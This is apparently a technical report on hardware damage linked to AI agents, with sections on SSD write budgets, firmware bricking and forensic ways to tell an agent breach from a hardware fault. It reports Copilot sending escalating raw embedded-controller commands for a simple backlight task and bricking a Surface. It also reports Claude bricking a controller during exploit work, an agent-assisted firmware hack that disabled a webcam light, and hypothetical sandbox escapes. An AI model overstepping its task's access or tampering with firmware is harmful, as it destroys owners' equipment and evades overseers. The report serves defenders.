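A total-write budget lets a sandbox write quickly but limits how much it can write in a day or a month. For a 600 TBW drive to last five years, writes must average no more than 329 GB a day. If the operator reserves 129 GB of that for the operating system and other programs, eight sandboxes can have 25 GB each from the remaining 200 GB. A process writing at the average rate on Fan's drive would use the entire 200 GB in less than three hours.

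Linux control groups count the bytes each group writes to a drive, but they have no setting that stops a group at a chosen total. The operator needs a separate program that checks the count regularly and pauses the sandbox or sends an alert when the count reaches the budget. The program must also save the running total, because the count is lost when the system removes the group. Codex had no built-in alternative at the time of the fault. *Beyond Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that version 0.142.2 had controls on token use but none on disk writes.

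macOS already monitors writes in a similar way. In the user's crash report, the system had flagged Codex three times for exceeding 2,147 MB of writes. At the average rate on Fan's drive, a program would pass that amount in under two minutes. Apple also gives developers reports on disk writes and advises them to avoid rewriting whole files for small changes. It recommends databases such as SQLite for data that changes often, so the choice of SQLite was not itself the mistake in Codex. The trouble was the amount of data that Codex put into it.

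A budget that stops a sandbox can interrupt legitimate work. A large build may use a day's allowance by noon, and stopping a database during a write can leave a task unfinished. A budget that only sends an alert avoids this but lets the writing continue until someone responds. Either kind would miss a logger that runs in the agent program if it counted only writes from commands. Some delayed writes can also escape the count, for the same reason they can escape a bandwidth limit.

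### Drive-health alerts

A drive keeps counters that monitoring software can read through a standard called SMART. On drives that use NVMe, the usual connection for fast solid-state storage, "Data Units Written" gives the total data received from the host. Each unit is 512,000 bytes, so Vaughan's example reading of 51,513,788 corresponds to about 26.4 TB. "Percentage Used" is the manufacturer's estimate of how much of the drive's life is gone, and it can pass 100 while the drive still works. "Available Spare" shows how much of the reserve for worn or faulty flash remains.

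The NVMe standard defines Data Units Written as data the host sends to the drive, so the counter leaves out write amplification inside the drive. The article on users' SSDs instead describes it as the volume written to the flash itself. The counter can be compared with TBW, which also counts host data. Percentage Used is usually a better guide to actual wear because the manufacturer can account for the drive's internal activity.

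An alert on the amount of data written each day is more useful than one on a high Percentage Used value. On a 600 TBW drive, Percentage Used rises one point for roughly every 6 TB written under the manufacturer's assumed workload. Writing that much at Fan's rate takes more than three days, whereas an alert set at 329 GB a day would have triggered within about five hours.

These counters show wear only after it has happened. They also cover the whole drive, so the operator still has to find out which program is responsible, for example by comparing the bytes written by each process. An agent in a virtual machine usually sees a virtual disk and cannot check the physical drive, so the monitoring has to run on the host. A drive with healthy readings can still fail suddenly from an electronic fault.

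### Temporary storage in memory

Data that nobody needs to keep, such as build files and diagnostic logs, can go into a file system held in memory (tmpfs on Linux). Some Codex users redirected the log database there while they waited for a fix, so logging continued without writing to the drive.

The main drawback is that a restart erases the data. Vaughan considers this harmless for the Codex log, which holds no conversations, but the erased data could include evidence about a crash. The files also take memory from other programs. If the host runs short of memory and has swap space on the same drive, the kernel may move the files there, causing the writes that the operator was trying to avoid. A size limit on the temporary file system reduces this risk, although programs may fail when it fills up.

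Several guides to the Codex fault recommended moving the log to /tmp. This folder is in memory on some Linux systems, but on others, and on a standard Mac, it is on the drive, where moving the log would not reduce the writes. The folder's location therefore needs checking too.

Other users blocked new rows with a rule in the database. The developer ferstar, who published such a rule, tested it on a Windows computer, where the row count stayed at 76,387 after an attempted insertion. The rule leaves the user without local diagnostic records. It applies only to that database file, so a later version of Codex that creates a new one could start logging again.

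## How software commands disable firmware and devices

A single command can disable a device in moments if it corrupts the firmware or settings that the device needs to start, whereas wearing out a drive takes months of writing. The command does not have to overload or overheat anything, and it is sent the same way as a command that dims the screen. The user may notice nothing until the next restart.

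### From a command to stored firmware

A laptop contains several small computers besides its main processor. One of them, the embedded controller, typically manages the battery, fans and keyboard. The drive, network card and webcam have controllers too. Each runs its own firmware, usually from flash memory or a similar chip that keeps its contents without power. The main board also has firmware, called UEFI (or BIOS, the name of an older kind), which prepares the processor, memory and screen before the operating system starts.

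When a program sends a command to one of these controllers, the driver carries it out by writing to the controller's registers, small storage locations inside the device. The processor often accesses registers through memory addresses, like ordinary memory, but writing to a register can make the device act.

Most of these actions are temporary. A new fan speed, for example, lasts until something changes it or the machine restarts. Other actions change the stored contents by saving a setting, erasing a block of flash or starting a firmware update. The kernel checks who is sending the command but usually has no information on what it will do to that particular device. Some drivers accept only a short list of safe requests, while others, often meant for debugging, forward whatever they receive, so only the controller's own checks can stop a harmful write.

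Many controllers run their firmware from a copy that they load into working memory at startup. If a command corrupts the stored version, the running copy stays intact, so the computer keeps working until the next start, when the controller loads the corrupted version and fails. An agent can therefore send a destructive command, receive a harmless-looking reply and go on with its task. If the damage is in the main board's firmware, the processor may not get far enough at startup to turn on the screen or keyboard. According to IlSoftware.it's *PC bloccato dopo un aggiornamento BIOS*, the computer then looks dead even though it may have no faulty component. Days can pass between the command and the failure, so the owner may blame whatever ran just before the restart.

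### The Surface laptop

Claburn (2026) reported one such case in *Microsoft has mostly repaired flaw in Surface hardware*, published by the technology news site The Register on 12 June. Jack Darcy, a security researcher in Australia, had asked Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot to adjust the screen backlight on a Surface laptop. By his account, Copilot wrote and ran four increasingly aggressive scripts that sent raw commands to the embedded controller to find the values that control the backlight.

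The scripts tried numbered commands in turn without distinguishing those that read a value from those that write one. Darcy says Surface controllers mix both kinds in the same range of numbers, so no part of the range is safe to search. Some commands wrote meaningless data to the controller. A Surface in this state should keep running because its controller has already loaded its firmware into memory, but it cannot reboot.

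Trial and error was riskier here than on most software, where a failed attempt usually produces an error message and changes nothing, because an attempt could itself do the damage. Commenters under Slashdot's *Microsoft Surface Flaw Allowed Unprotected Devices To Be Bricked* pointed out that Windows has a standard interface for screen brightness, so the task did not require such deep access.

Claburn reports that the flaw affects only devices whose owners have disabled both Secure Boot, which lets only approved code run at startup, and Secured-core, a wider set of protections. Microsoft also lists disabled Secure Boot as a condition, and adds that the user must have administrator rights. Darcy and Microsoft describe the fault and its consequences differently.

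| Point | Darcy | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the fault | The embedded controller has no defense against arbitrary writes | An outdated UEFI interface |
| Result | A permanently bricked laptop that needs a new main board | A boot loop, in which the computer keeps restarting |
| Devices affected | Apparently all Surface models except the Surface Go, with Arm versions untested | "Some devices" |

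The two descriptions of the result may be partly compatible, because an owner who could not interrupt a boot loop or rewrite the firmware would experience the loop as a bricked computer. Claburn's article is also unclear about which firmware changed, mentioning damage to the embedded controller's firmware in one place and to the UEFI firmware in another. Microsoft thanked Darcy for the report and released a fix, which is good evidence of a real flaw, but the details of what Copilot did come from Darcy alone. Although owners have complained for years of Surface devices that will not start, Claburn could not establish whether this flaw caused any of those failures.

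Microsoft told The Register that the flaw allows "no realistic attack scenario", because an attacker with administrator rights could already do almost anything. This is a reasonable judgment about attackers. The "single packet" in the article's headline is a command sent inside the laptop, so nobody could disable a Surface just by sending it a message over the internet. But Darcy's laptop failed during an ordinary request, with no attacker involved. According to Slashdot, the conditions for this failure can apply to people who run Linux, and to Windows users who turn off the protections to run games or custom drivers.

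Microsoft had been distributing the fix for about 90 days before the article appeared. It says the updates cover most of the affected devices, so some may remain vulnerable even if their owners install every update.

### An industrial controller

The security company Forescout lost a device in a similar way during a 2026 experiment. Its researchers were using Claude Code to attack a WAGO programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs industrial machinery. Cybersecurity Dive notes that they owned the controller and worked in a test environment, so no factory or water plant was at risk.

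The researchers already had a working attack for a related WAGO model and asked Claude to adapt it. Claude pursued several false leads, and a researcher had to correct it and supply parts of the analysis. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model use. The adapted attack let Claude run code of its choice on the controller.

In a new session, the researchers asked Claude to extend the attack into a program for controlling the device remotely. Claude tested increasingly complex code while exploring the controller's memory layout. One version wrote to a range of addresses connected to the flash chip and permanently disabled the controller.

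In both this case and Darcy's, the agent explored an unfamiliar device by sending it commands, some of which changed permanent storage. Copilot had a harmless task, whereas Claude was doing what the researchers had asked when it disabled the controller. Forescout concludes that an authorized agent making a mistake on a physical system is a more immediate danger than an agent deciding to attack one. The Surface case supports this view, although two cases give little evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

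The experiment does not show that an agent is more likely than a person to brick a device. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the first attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and might also have kept the controller working. The company also suggests that a debugger, a tool for observing a program as it runs, would have made failed attempts easier to diagnose. Stronger separation between the controller's network services and its hardware could have limited the damage.

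"Bricked" is also better supported than "destroyed", because Forescout reports neither a burned-out component nor an attempt to rewrite the flash chip with outside equipment. The stronger word appears in the title of an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test*, which has AI-generated text.

### The network cards of 2008

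Software disabled hardware in this way long before AI agents existed. In August 2008, people testing version 2.6.27 of the Linux kernel began to report that their Intel network cards had stopped working. The kernel had corrupted the storage that held each card's settings, including the hardware address that identifies the card on a network. The reports in Ubuntu's bug record, which Jones opened as *2.6.27 e1000e driver places Intel ICH8 and ICH9 gigE chipsets at risk*, involve only two families of Intel network parts.

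The cause was hard to find. Corbet (2008), in *e1000e and the joy of development kernels*, pointed out that anyone who triggered the fault had to replace the affected hardware before they could trigger it again. Some of the failures coincided with graphics driver crashes, so one developer suspected the graphics software. Linux distributors responded more than a month after the first report. Most withdrew the affected kernels, and Ubuntu blocked the network driver.

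In *disable CONFIG_DYNAMIC_FTRACE due to possible memory corruption on module unload*, Rostedt (2008) identified the likely source on 15 October as ftrace, a kernel feature that records which functions run. Two days later, Brandeburg (2008), an Intel engineer, explained in Ubuntu's bug record how this happened. Ftrace had stored the address of startup code from another part of the kernel. The kernel discarded that code once it had run, and later used the same address for the network card's control registers. When ftrace tried to modify the old code, it wrote to the registers instead. This sent the card meaningless commands that could corrupt a byte of its storage or erase a whole block. The damage became apparent the next time the driver loaded.

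Brandeburg concluded that the network driver was never at fault. Rostedt (2008), the developer of ftrace, replied that there were two bugs, because ftrace needed better safeguards on where it wrote, but the driver should never have allowed a random write to brick the card. His argument is persuasive because fixing ftrace alone would have left the cards exposed to stray writes from other parts of the kernel.

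Intel had already dealt with the second bug. Two weeks before anyone found the cause, the patch *e1000e* (Brandeburg and Allan, 2008) changed the driver so that the hardware would ignore any attempt to write to or erase the card's settings. To allow writes again, a user had to change a driver setting and switch the machine off and on. The protection worked no matter which program was responsible, so the same approach would also stop an agent's mistaken command.

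### Virtual machines and passthrough

One Ubuntu tester who lost a card vowed never again to try an unfinished release outside a virtual machine. A virtual machine would have helped, because a stray write in the guest's kernel can normally corrupt only the settings of an emulated card. Those settings are data on the host, and the operator can replace them by creating a new virtual machine.

The same applies to an agent. An ordinary guest has no Surface embedded controller, so scripts like Copilot's would have nothing to command. The guest's UEFI firmware is a file or an area of memory on the host. Unless it escapes, an agent with full administrator rights inside the guest can ruin everything there without changing any physical device's firmware.

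Passing a physical device through to the guest restores much of the danger, because a command that erases the device's firmware has the same effect as on the host. Most computers with passthrough have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory a device can access. It protects the host's memory from the device but does not check whether the guest's commands are safe for the device.

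Deleting the virtual machine does not undo a change to the device's firmware, so a bricked device stays bricked and any other alteration remains for the next user. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* shows how practical such alterations have become. The engineer, Chaz Schlarp, used Claude Opus 5 to work on the firmware of five devices, including a webcam, a microphone and a monitor, in 13 hours of agent work and just under 100 prompts. Among other changes, Schlarp disabled the webcam's recording light. An operator who has given an untrusted agent full control of a device should therefore reinstall or check its firmware before using the device elsewhere.

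Giving a guest access to only part of a device carries less risk. On a network card divided into virtual functions, the host usually keeps the main function, which handles firmware updates and settings for the whole card. A guest with one virtual function can send and receive traffic but normally can't replace the firmware. An operator can also give a container access to a device without a hypervisor feature, by exposing the device's file to it. Docker's "privileged" mode exposes all of the host's devices.

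An agent can also reach some devices over the network, without passthrough. Forescout's controller was on the network and the attack did not require a password, so a virtual machine with local network access could have sent the same data. The operator therefore also has to block connections to equipment the agent does not need, such as industrial controllers, printers and routers.

### Defenses in the device and the host

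The table applies four defenses to the three cases. The answers are inferences from how each failure happened, since nobody has tested them.

| Defense | Surface laptop | Industrial controller | Network cards of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No administrator rights for the agent or user | Would have prevented it | No help, as the attack needed no login | No help, as the fault was in the kernel |
| Virtual machine without passthrough | Would have prevented it | No help, as the attack used the network | Would have prevented it, if the faulty kernel ran only in the guest |
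| Signed firmware updates | Might have helped, if the check covered the commands sent | Probably no help, as the code wrote to flash directly | No help, as the kernel changed settings directly |
| Physical write protection | Would have prevented it, if it covered the right chip | Would have prevented it, if it covered that part of the flash | Would have prevented it |

The simplest defense on a developer's own computer is to withhold administrator rights from the agent. This fails if the agent can obtain those rights without a password, or if the user approves a request for them without understanding the command. Operators can also remove debugging drivers that forward raw commands, since few programming tasks require them.

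With signed firmware, the manufacturer attaches a cryptographic signature to each update, and the device rejects any update without a valid one. Many devices lack this protection. Of Schlarp's five devices, only a small lamp had any, and he got around it easily. The code that checks signatures must also be stored where an attacker cannot rewrite it. TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops?* describes a user with physical access to a laptop who altered the checking code so that it approved everything. A signature proves only who made an update, so it cannot prevent a genuine update from failing halfway.

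Secure Boot applies the same idea when the computer starts. According to *Microsoft Surface security*, a trusted authority must have signed all code that runs as part of it. Because the check happens at startup, Secure Boot does not directly block a later write to a controller. It probably helped on Surface devices because operating systems often restrict unsigned drivers and raw hardware access while it is on. Leaving it on is worthwhile, but it does not replace a check in the controller.

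Physical write protection is harder to defeat because software cannot change it. Darcy says that devices commonly require someone to hold down a button or connect a jumper, a small wire link on the circuit board, before they accept arbitrary writes. But a person must then be present for every update, which is impractical for a company with thousands of machines. Physical protection also doesn't suit storage that the device has to update in normal use. A lock set by software, like the one in Intel's 2008 patch, is more convenient but weaker. An agent with administrator rights could change the driver setting, and the card would accept writes after someone next switched the machine off and on.

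### Recovery

When a firmware update failed on a Framework laptop, the manufacturer's support staff told the owner to buy a new main board for at least 500 Canadian dollars. *Fixing a bricked AMD 7040 series Framework 13” laptop with $20 tools* (Quantum, 2026) describes how the owner rewrote the firmware himself with equipment costing about 20 US dollars. The laptop's flash chip runs at 1.8 volts, and IlSoftware.it warns that a programming tool with a higher voltage could damage the chip or other parts of the board.

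Many of the network cards that testers called destroyed in 2008 were also recoverable. Seifried (2009), in *Security Lessons*, wrote that owners could restore them with ethtool, a standard Linux program for managing network cards, and that Intel had reportedly supplied firmware images. Ubuntu's bug record included a warning against using one of Intel's own tools, which could make the problem worse by leaving the computer unable to detect the card at all.

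Brandeburg had urged testers to save a copy of their card's settings before anything went wrong. A copy from the same card is best because it includes the card's own hardware address. The owner should keep it on another machine so that it can still be read if the computer cannot start.

Some computers have a more convenient safeguard, such as separate recovery firmware, a second copy of the main firmware, or a way to load an image from a USB drive when the main copy fails. Dell documents such procedures for many of its models. These features usually protect the main board's firmware and may not cover the embedded controller or attached devices. Before an agent writes to a device's firmware, the operator should confirm that the recovery method works by restoring a saved image to a spare device of the same model.

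## What ordinary hardware faults look like

Computers also crash, corrupt files and fail permanently when no agent is involved. An operator who finds a failed host after an agent session therefore needs to know how parts ordinarily fail, how often they fail and what records the failures leave. Some of these records don't prove that a part is failing, because software can produce the same entries.

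### Memory and processor errors

Server memory stores check bits alongside the data, a scheme called error-correcting code (ECC). A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Seven of them can locate any single wrong bit among the 64 data bits and the seven check bits themselves, because seven bits have 128 possible values and there are only 72 cases to distinguish, an error in one of those 71 bits or no error. The eighth lets the hardware detect two wrong bits but not locate them.

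When one bit in memory is wrong, the hardware repairs it and the kernel logs a corrected error, usually with the memory module's location. Two wrong bits cause an uncorrected error. The kernel then kills the program that was using the data or, if it can't confine the problem, stops the whole machine. A failing module typically produces repeated errors at the same place.

Most laptops and desktops lack this kind of memory, so a flipped bit leaves no record and the user sees only programs that crash at random. A program that writes to the wrong address causes similar crashes, but it doesn't normally produce an ECC entry, because the hardware computes matching check bits for whatever value a program stores. The exception is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. A burst of corrected errors can therefore come from software,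 though a faulty module is a much more likely cause.

Processors check their caches and internal connections in a similar way and report errors as machine checks. The processor records which unit detected the error, whether the hardware corrected it and often the address involved. Linux labels these errors "Hardware Error" in its log, and Windows logs them under WHEA. An uncorrected machine check may stop the machine before the kernel can save anything, but the record often survives a reset and appears in the log after the restart.

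A machine check is strong evidence of a hardware problem, but the fault may be in the memory or the power supply rather than the processor. Software can also cause a machine check, for example when a tuning program sets the voltage too low or a driver waits for a device that never responds.

Some defective processors never report a machine check. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) lists kernel crashes and watchdog timeouts among the signs that have led to the discovery of defective chips at Google. A watchdog is a timer that resets a machine whose operating system has stopped responding. Kernel bugs cause the same crashes and resets, as did the misfired attack that locked up Dinaburg's computer. Checking other machines with the same kernel version helps distinguish a kernel bug, which tends to affect many of them,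 from a defective chip, which affects only one.

### Graphics processors and Xid codes

Nvidia's driver reports GPU errors in the kernel log as numbered Xid codes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) groups the codes by what clears the error. Lablup makes software for running AI clusters, and its data come from 63 servers with a total of 504 GPUs.

| Xid code | Meaning | What usually clears it |
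|---|---|---|
| 79 | The host has lost contact with the GPU | Restarting the server |
| 119 | The GPU's control processor did not answer in time | Resetting the GPU |
| 145, 149 | Error on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs | Resetting the GPU |
| 31 | Access to an invalid address in GPU memory | Restarting the program |
| 43 | The GPU stopped processing a program's work | Restarting the program |
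| 94 | Memory error that the GPU confined to the affected program | Restarting the program |

The remedy for an error does not show what caused it. Code 94 records a hardware memory error, even though restarting the program is enough to continue. Code 31 usually comes from a programming mistake that an agent writing GPU code can easily make, such as reading past the end of an array, but a failing GPU can also produce it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) excludes codes 13 and 43 because users' programs usually cause them without harming the GPU. Codes 79 and 119 point more strongly to hardware, although driver and firmware bugs can also trigger them.

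Many faults produce no Xid code. Lablup notes that the GPU driver does not report failed network cards or a connection to the host that has dropped to a lower speed. A program that runs out of GPU memory usually prints its own error message and also produces no Xid code.

### Drives, power and cooling

As a drive wears out, its SMART counters show less spare flash and more unrecoverable errors, and the kernel logs failed reads and writes. If a drive's controller fails suddenly, timeouts may be the only sign. A driver or power-saving bug can also make a healthy drive stop responding, and a crash can damage the file system on a healthy drive.

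Some drive counters reflect software as much as hardware. Writes from any program raise Percentage Used, as writes to the Codex log did. The unsafe shutdown count rises when a power supply fails, but also when a user holds down the power button on a frozen machine.

Drives can also return wrong data without reporting an error. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2008 study of 1.53 million drives at the storage company NetApp, in which researchers counted over 400,000 mismatches between data and checksums in 41 months.

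A failing power supply often cuts out under heavy load, before the operating system can log anything. At the next start, the system records only that the last shutdown was not clean. It records the same thing after someone resets a frozen machine.

Servers usually keep a more informative record in their management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that runs even when the server is off, as long as the board has standby power. The controller's event log records voltage, temperature, fan and power supply alarms, many memory errors, and watchdog resets, and it survives a reinstallation of the operating system. A power supply failure in this log is good evidence of a hardware fault, but a watchdog reset shows only that the system stopped responding, which exhausted memory or a kernel bug can also cause. On many servers, a program with administrator rights can make the controller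 cut the power or clear the log, so the record is not fully independent of the host's software. Personal computers rarely have such a controller.

Cooling usually fails because of dust, a worn fan or a broken pump. The sensors then show high temperatures, and the processor may log that it has throttled. A runaway program can produce the same signs on a healthy machine, but the fan speed helps identify the cause. A hot chip with its fan at full speed suggests heavy load or blocked airflow. If the fan has stopped, it is probably dead or set incorrectly.

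### How often large GPU clusters fail

Operators of large clusters expect failures every day. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed most of them to hardware. Lablup's own cluster had 17 failures in 55 days in 2025. Five involved NVLink, two were memory errors, two were GPUs that had lost contact with the host, and one was a control processor that did not respond. The other seven, which included unreachable servers and poor performance, had no Xid code.

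Although the clusters differ greatly in size, their rates per GPU are similar. Meta had one interruption per 5.8 years of GPU operation, assuming all its GPUs ran throughout, and Lablup had one failure per 4.5 years. At these rates, a server with eight GPUs would fail about once every seven to nine months, and an operator with 100 such servers would see a failure every two or three days, even without an attacker. The estimate is rough because the two companies counted different events, and it does not apply to a desktop computer that is idle most of the time.

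Over 855 days up to May 2024, Cui and colleagues measured how GPU faults affected users of Delta, a University of Illinois research system with 1,168 GPUs. NVLink errors occurred every 6.9 hours on average across the system. About a third of the affected jobs still finished, which the researchers credit to hardware that detects damaged messages and resends them. Each GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, equivalent to about seven minutes of downtime a day. In one incident, however, a failed control processor put a server out of service for 23 hours.

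The most common fault varies from one cluster to another. Cui and colleagues found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. But in data from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which Lablup also cites, memory errors made up 38.9% of failures. Another 28% were software failures within a server, so a cluster's failure statistics can cover more than hardware faults.

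Lablup's operators also withdrew the same few servers repeatedly, with three of the 63 accounting for over half of all exclusions. Some exclusions were precautions, so not every one indicates a defect. A server's history is still worth checking, because a machine that has failed before is more likely to cause the next crash. The lack of a warning is less informative, because Lablup searched 751 measurements for signs that preceded ten GPU failures and found none that worked consistently across the different types of failure.

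### Silent data corruption

All these records depend on the hardware or operating system detecting a problem. In silent data corruption, the hardware produces a wrong result and reports no error. ECC doesn't catch a processor's miscalculation, because the memory stores the wrong answer with check bits that match it.

A faulty core can make an intact file look as if someone had altered it. Many programs protect data with a checksum, a short value calculated from the data. The writer stores data *d* with the checksum *f(d)*, and a reader later recalculates *f(d)* and compares it with the stored value. If a faulty core gets one bit of the checksum wrong when the file is saved, every healthy machine that reads the file afterwards will report a mismatch, just as it would if someone had changed *d*.

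*When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026), from the data-protection company Rubrik, describes a case that began in April 2024. Rubrik's storage software occasionally failed to decrypt data, giving the error "message authentication failed". The software encrypts data and adds a 16-byte tag, a kind of checksum that also depends on a secret key, so that an outsider can't forge it. A failed tag check is supposed to mean that the data has changed.

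Rubrik's engineers audited their code and found some bugs, but none that explained the errors. They then had the software decrypt each data key immediately after encrypting it, and again after storing it. About two months later, the first check failed before the data had reached a drive, which ruled out storage as the cause. The failures within any one period came from the same cloud server, regardless of which program was running. The cloud provider twice retired the suspect server before the engineers could examine it.

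When the engineers isolated one, they could reproduce the error by repeating the operation millions of times. It appeared with three cryptographic libraries, but disappeared when they used a version that avoided the processor's special encryption instructions. They traced it to PCLMULQDQ, a multiplication instruction that helps calculate the tag. In one example it returned the byte ab instead of aa, a one-bit difference. The encrypted data was correct and only the tag was wrong, so the engineers could skip the tag and recover the data after checking it against other stored checksums.

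The evidence for a hardware fault is strong, because another virtual machine with the same processor model did not show the error. But that evidence comes from Rubrik, whose own software was the other suspect. Rubrik's engineers had access only to a virtual machine, so they could not inspect the physical chip. Microsoft's Azure, which ran the server, could not establish a definite cause.

A machine can also miscalculate a checksum when it reads a file. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a storage program at Alibaba that reported mismatches for weeks before engineers found a processor with a faulty checksum instruction. The same file passes on a healthy machine if the error arose during reading, but fails on every machine if it arose during writing, as in Rubrik's case. After a write error, the operator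 needs a backup or a second checksum to show that the data is intact.

Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* quotes a Google engineer on an even more misleading fault, in which a faulty core encrypted data that only the same core could decrypt. To the data's owner, this would look much like ransomware.

### How common faulty chips are

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) drew wide attention to the problem by describing "mercurial" cores at Google, which miscalculate only occasionally. The paper reports roughly a few such cores per several thousand machines. Meta began testing for the problem in 2019 and found about one affected device in a thousand, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. The table compares these early reports with later measurements.

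| Company and year of report | Population | Period | Chips or machines causing silent corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Undisclosed part of its fleet | Not stated | A few cores per several thousand machines |
| Meta, 2022 | Undisclosed part of its fleet | From 2019 | About 1 in 1,000 devices |
| Alibaba, 2023 | Over 1 million processors | 32 months | 0.36 in 1,000 processors |
| Google, 2025 | 11 server platforms over four generations | From about 2016 | About 1 in 1,000 chips |

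In the 2025 figures from Mitra and colleagues, the rate ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 per thousand across platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. They estimate that about 5 chips in 1,000 have a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. Many of these chips crash or hang rather than silently corrupting data. Alibaba's lower figure may partly reflect its tests, which Wang and colleagues say don't catch every fault.

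These rates are low for one computer but matter across a fleet. At one in a thousand, an operator with 5,000 processors would have about five that can silently corrupt data. A processor known to be faulty may also behave correctly for a long time. Mitra and colleagues measured a median rate equivalent to one wrong output per 1,220 hours of testing, or about seven weeks.

A short test therefore cannot clear a suspect machine. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested over 3,000 servers at Google that were already suspect or confirmed defective, and detected faults in 100. Only one of these failed when the test repeated a single instruction. The others failed only on longer sequences or whole programs, because the error depended on what the processor had just been doing. Unusually, a loop around one instruction could expose Rubrik's fault.

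GPUs can also produce wrong results without reporting an error. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs at ByteDance with confirmed silent faults and reports that standard stress tests miss over 60% of such devices. One fault corrupted a calculation that set the size of a block of data, so the program crashed later at a line of code that was correct. Another made a model's error rate jump during training. Engineers restarted training from the same saved state ten times, and the jump appeared in six runs, at different points. An ordinary software bug would usually have caused the jump at the same point each time. The paper does not give the number of GPUs in the cluster, so it provides no failure rate.

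### HP's firmware updates

In April 2026, firmware updates from HP stopped some business laptops from starting. Jacobs reports in *HP BIOS updates are bricking laptops through Windows Update* that Windows Update delivered the firmware as critical updates that could install automatically. Owners of two premium models, the ZBook Ultra G1a and the EliteBook X G1a, reported that their machines froze at startup, crashed or ran their fans at full speed. Some restored the older firmware over a network, but this worked only with HP's own network adapter.

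Other HP computers started but repeatedly asked for a recovery key for BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption. A security chip called the TPM holds the encryption key and releases it only if measurements of the startup software match the expected values. According to Windows Latest, the update changed these measurements without completing a related change of security certificates, so the chip kept treating the computer as altered. HP confirmed the recovery loop in an advisory covering its commercial laptops, desktops and workstations with recent versions of Windows 11, and published a workaround. Windows Latest suspects that the startup freezes have a related cause, but HP has not confirmed this.

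Both failures would be easy to blame on an agent. If an agent worked overnight and the laptop failed at the next restart, the symptoms would resemble those of the damaged Surface. The BitLocker demand would look like a response to tampering with the startup software. The operator should therefore compare the firmware version and update history with the manufacturer's advisories. If the machine won't start, fleet-management records may still show when the update arrived.

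### Wear from fluctuating loads

Heavy AI work can also damage equipment outside the computer. The OECD incident monitor entry *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* describes batteries, generators and cooling units that malfunction or wear out early because AI systems draw power so unevenly. In large training runs, thousands of GPUs calculate and then wait for data at the same time, so their power use can rise and fall together. Backup batteries that smooth out these swings may charge and discharge far more often than their designers expected.

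The mechanism is plausible, but the entry is an AI-generated summary and includes no failure rate or named site. It concerns data centers, so it is of little use for judging a single agent on a laptop, where power use changes far less. A data-center operator should still consider this kind of wear when several servers lose power together, since a failed battery or cooling unit can affect them all.

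Heavy use may wear out GPUs as well. Of the silent faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked at ByteDance, 25% appeared in tests before deployment and 40% only after about a year. They attribute the late faults to electrical stress from sustained computation, citing the manufacturer's analysis. Mitra and colleagues instead regard chips that fail in service as mainly weak from the start, because they fail well before normal aging should matter. Late onset alone cannot show which explanation is right, and 23 GPUs are too few to show how much faster a busy GPU fails.

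This kind of wear can occur without a sandbox failure. If a fan or battery fails after an agent has trained a model for a month, the load should appear in job records or control-group statistics, and other machines with similar workloads should show similar wear.

If an agent escaped its sandbox and raised a GPU's power limit, switched off a fan or rewrote firmware, the failed part could look the same as one that wore out normally. To tell them apart, the operator has to look for the changed setting, the unexpected firmware version or the process that issued the command. A worn battery or a run of Xid codes alone is not enough to show that an agent tampered with the hardware.

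## How operators tell a breach from a hardware fault

Suppose a workstation hard-locks overnight while a coding agent is working in a virtual machine on it. The operator finds that the screen is frozen, the keyboard doesn't respond, and other computers can't reach the workstation over the network. The cause could be a bad memory module, a kernel bug, a memory shortage or a failed attack on the kernel.

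The operator has to find out separately what froze the machine and whether the agent tried to leave its sandbox. For example, the agent may have unsuccessfully attacked the kernel an hour before an unrelated power fault froze the machine.

### Four explanations side by side

The table shows the evidence that favors each explanation.

| Evidence | Hardware fault | Software bug | Exhaustion | Attempted escape |
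|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's log before the freeze | Machine checks, memory errors or drive timeouts | Kernel errors in the same function each time | Out-of-memory kills or "No space left on device" | Kernel errors during unusual requests from the sandbox |
| Resource use before the freeze | Any level | Any level | Close to a limit, often after a steady rise | Any level |
| Agent's last actions | Ordinary, and different each time | Ordinary, and similar each time | A large build, test run or download | Building attack code or probing devices its task did not involve |
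| Other machines | Run the same work normally | Freeze if they have the same software version | Freeze if they have no more capacity | Freeze if they have the same flaw |
| Host after the reset | May freeze during any kind of work | Freezes when the same operation runs | Freezes under the same load | May have new files, accounts or logins |

A failure can have more than one cause. The attack that locked up Dinaburg's computer was an attempted escape that exploited a kernel bug. A memory shortage can trigger a bug in kernel code that runs only when memory is scarce, and a heavy build can make a weak power supply fail. An operator who finds evidence of either an attack or a failing part has therefore not ruled out the other.

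### Isolating the host and preserving evidence

A hard-locked machine probably can't do further harm, but it may reconnect to the network and restart the agent as soon as someone resets it. The operator should therefore unplug the network cable first, stop the agent's sessions on other machines and cancel any keys it could use elsewhere. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives other federal agencies similar advice in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), where the main containment steps include isolating affected systems, copying their contents as evidence and replacing passwords and keys.

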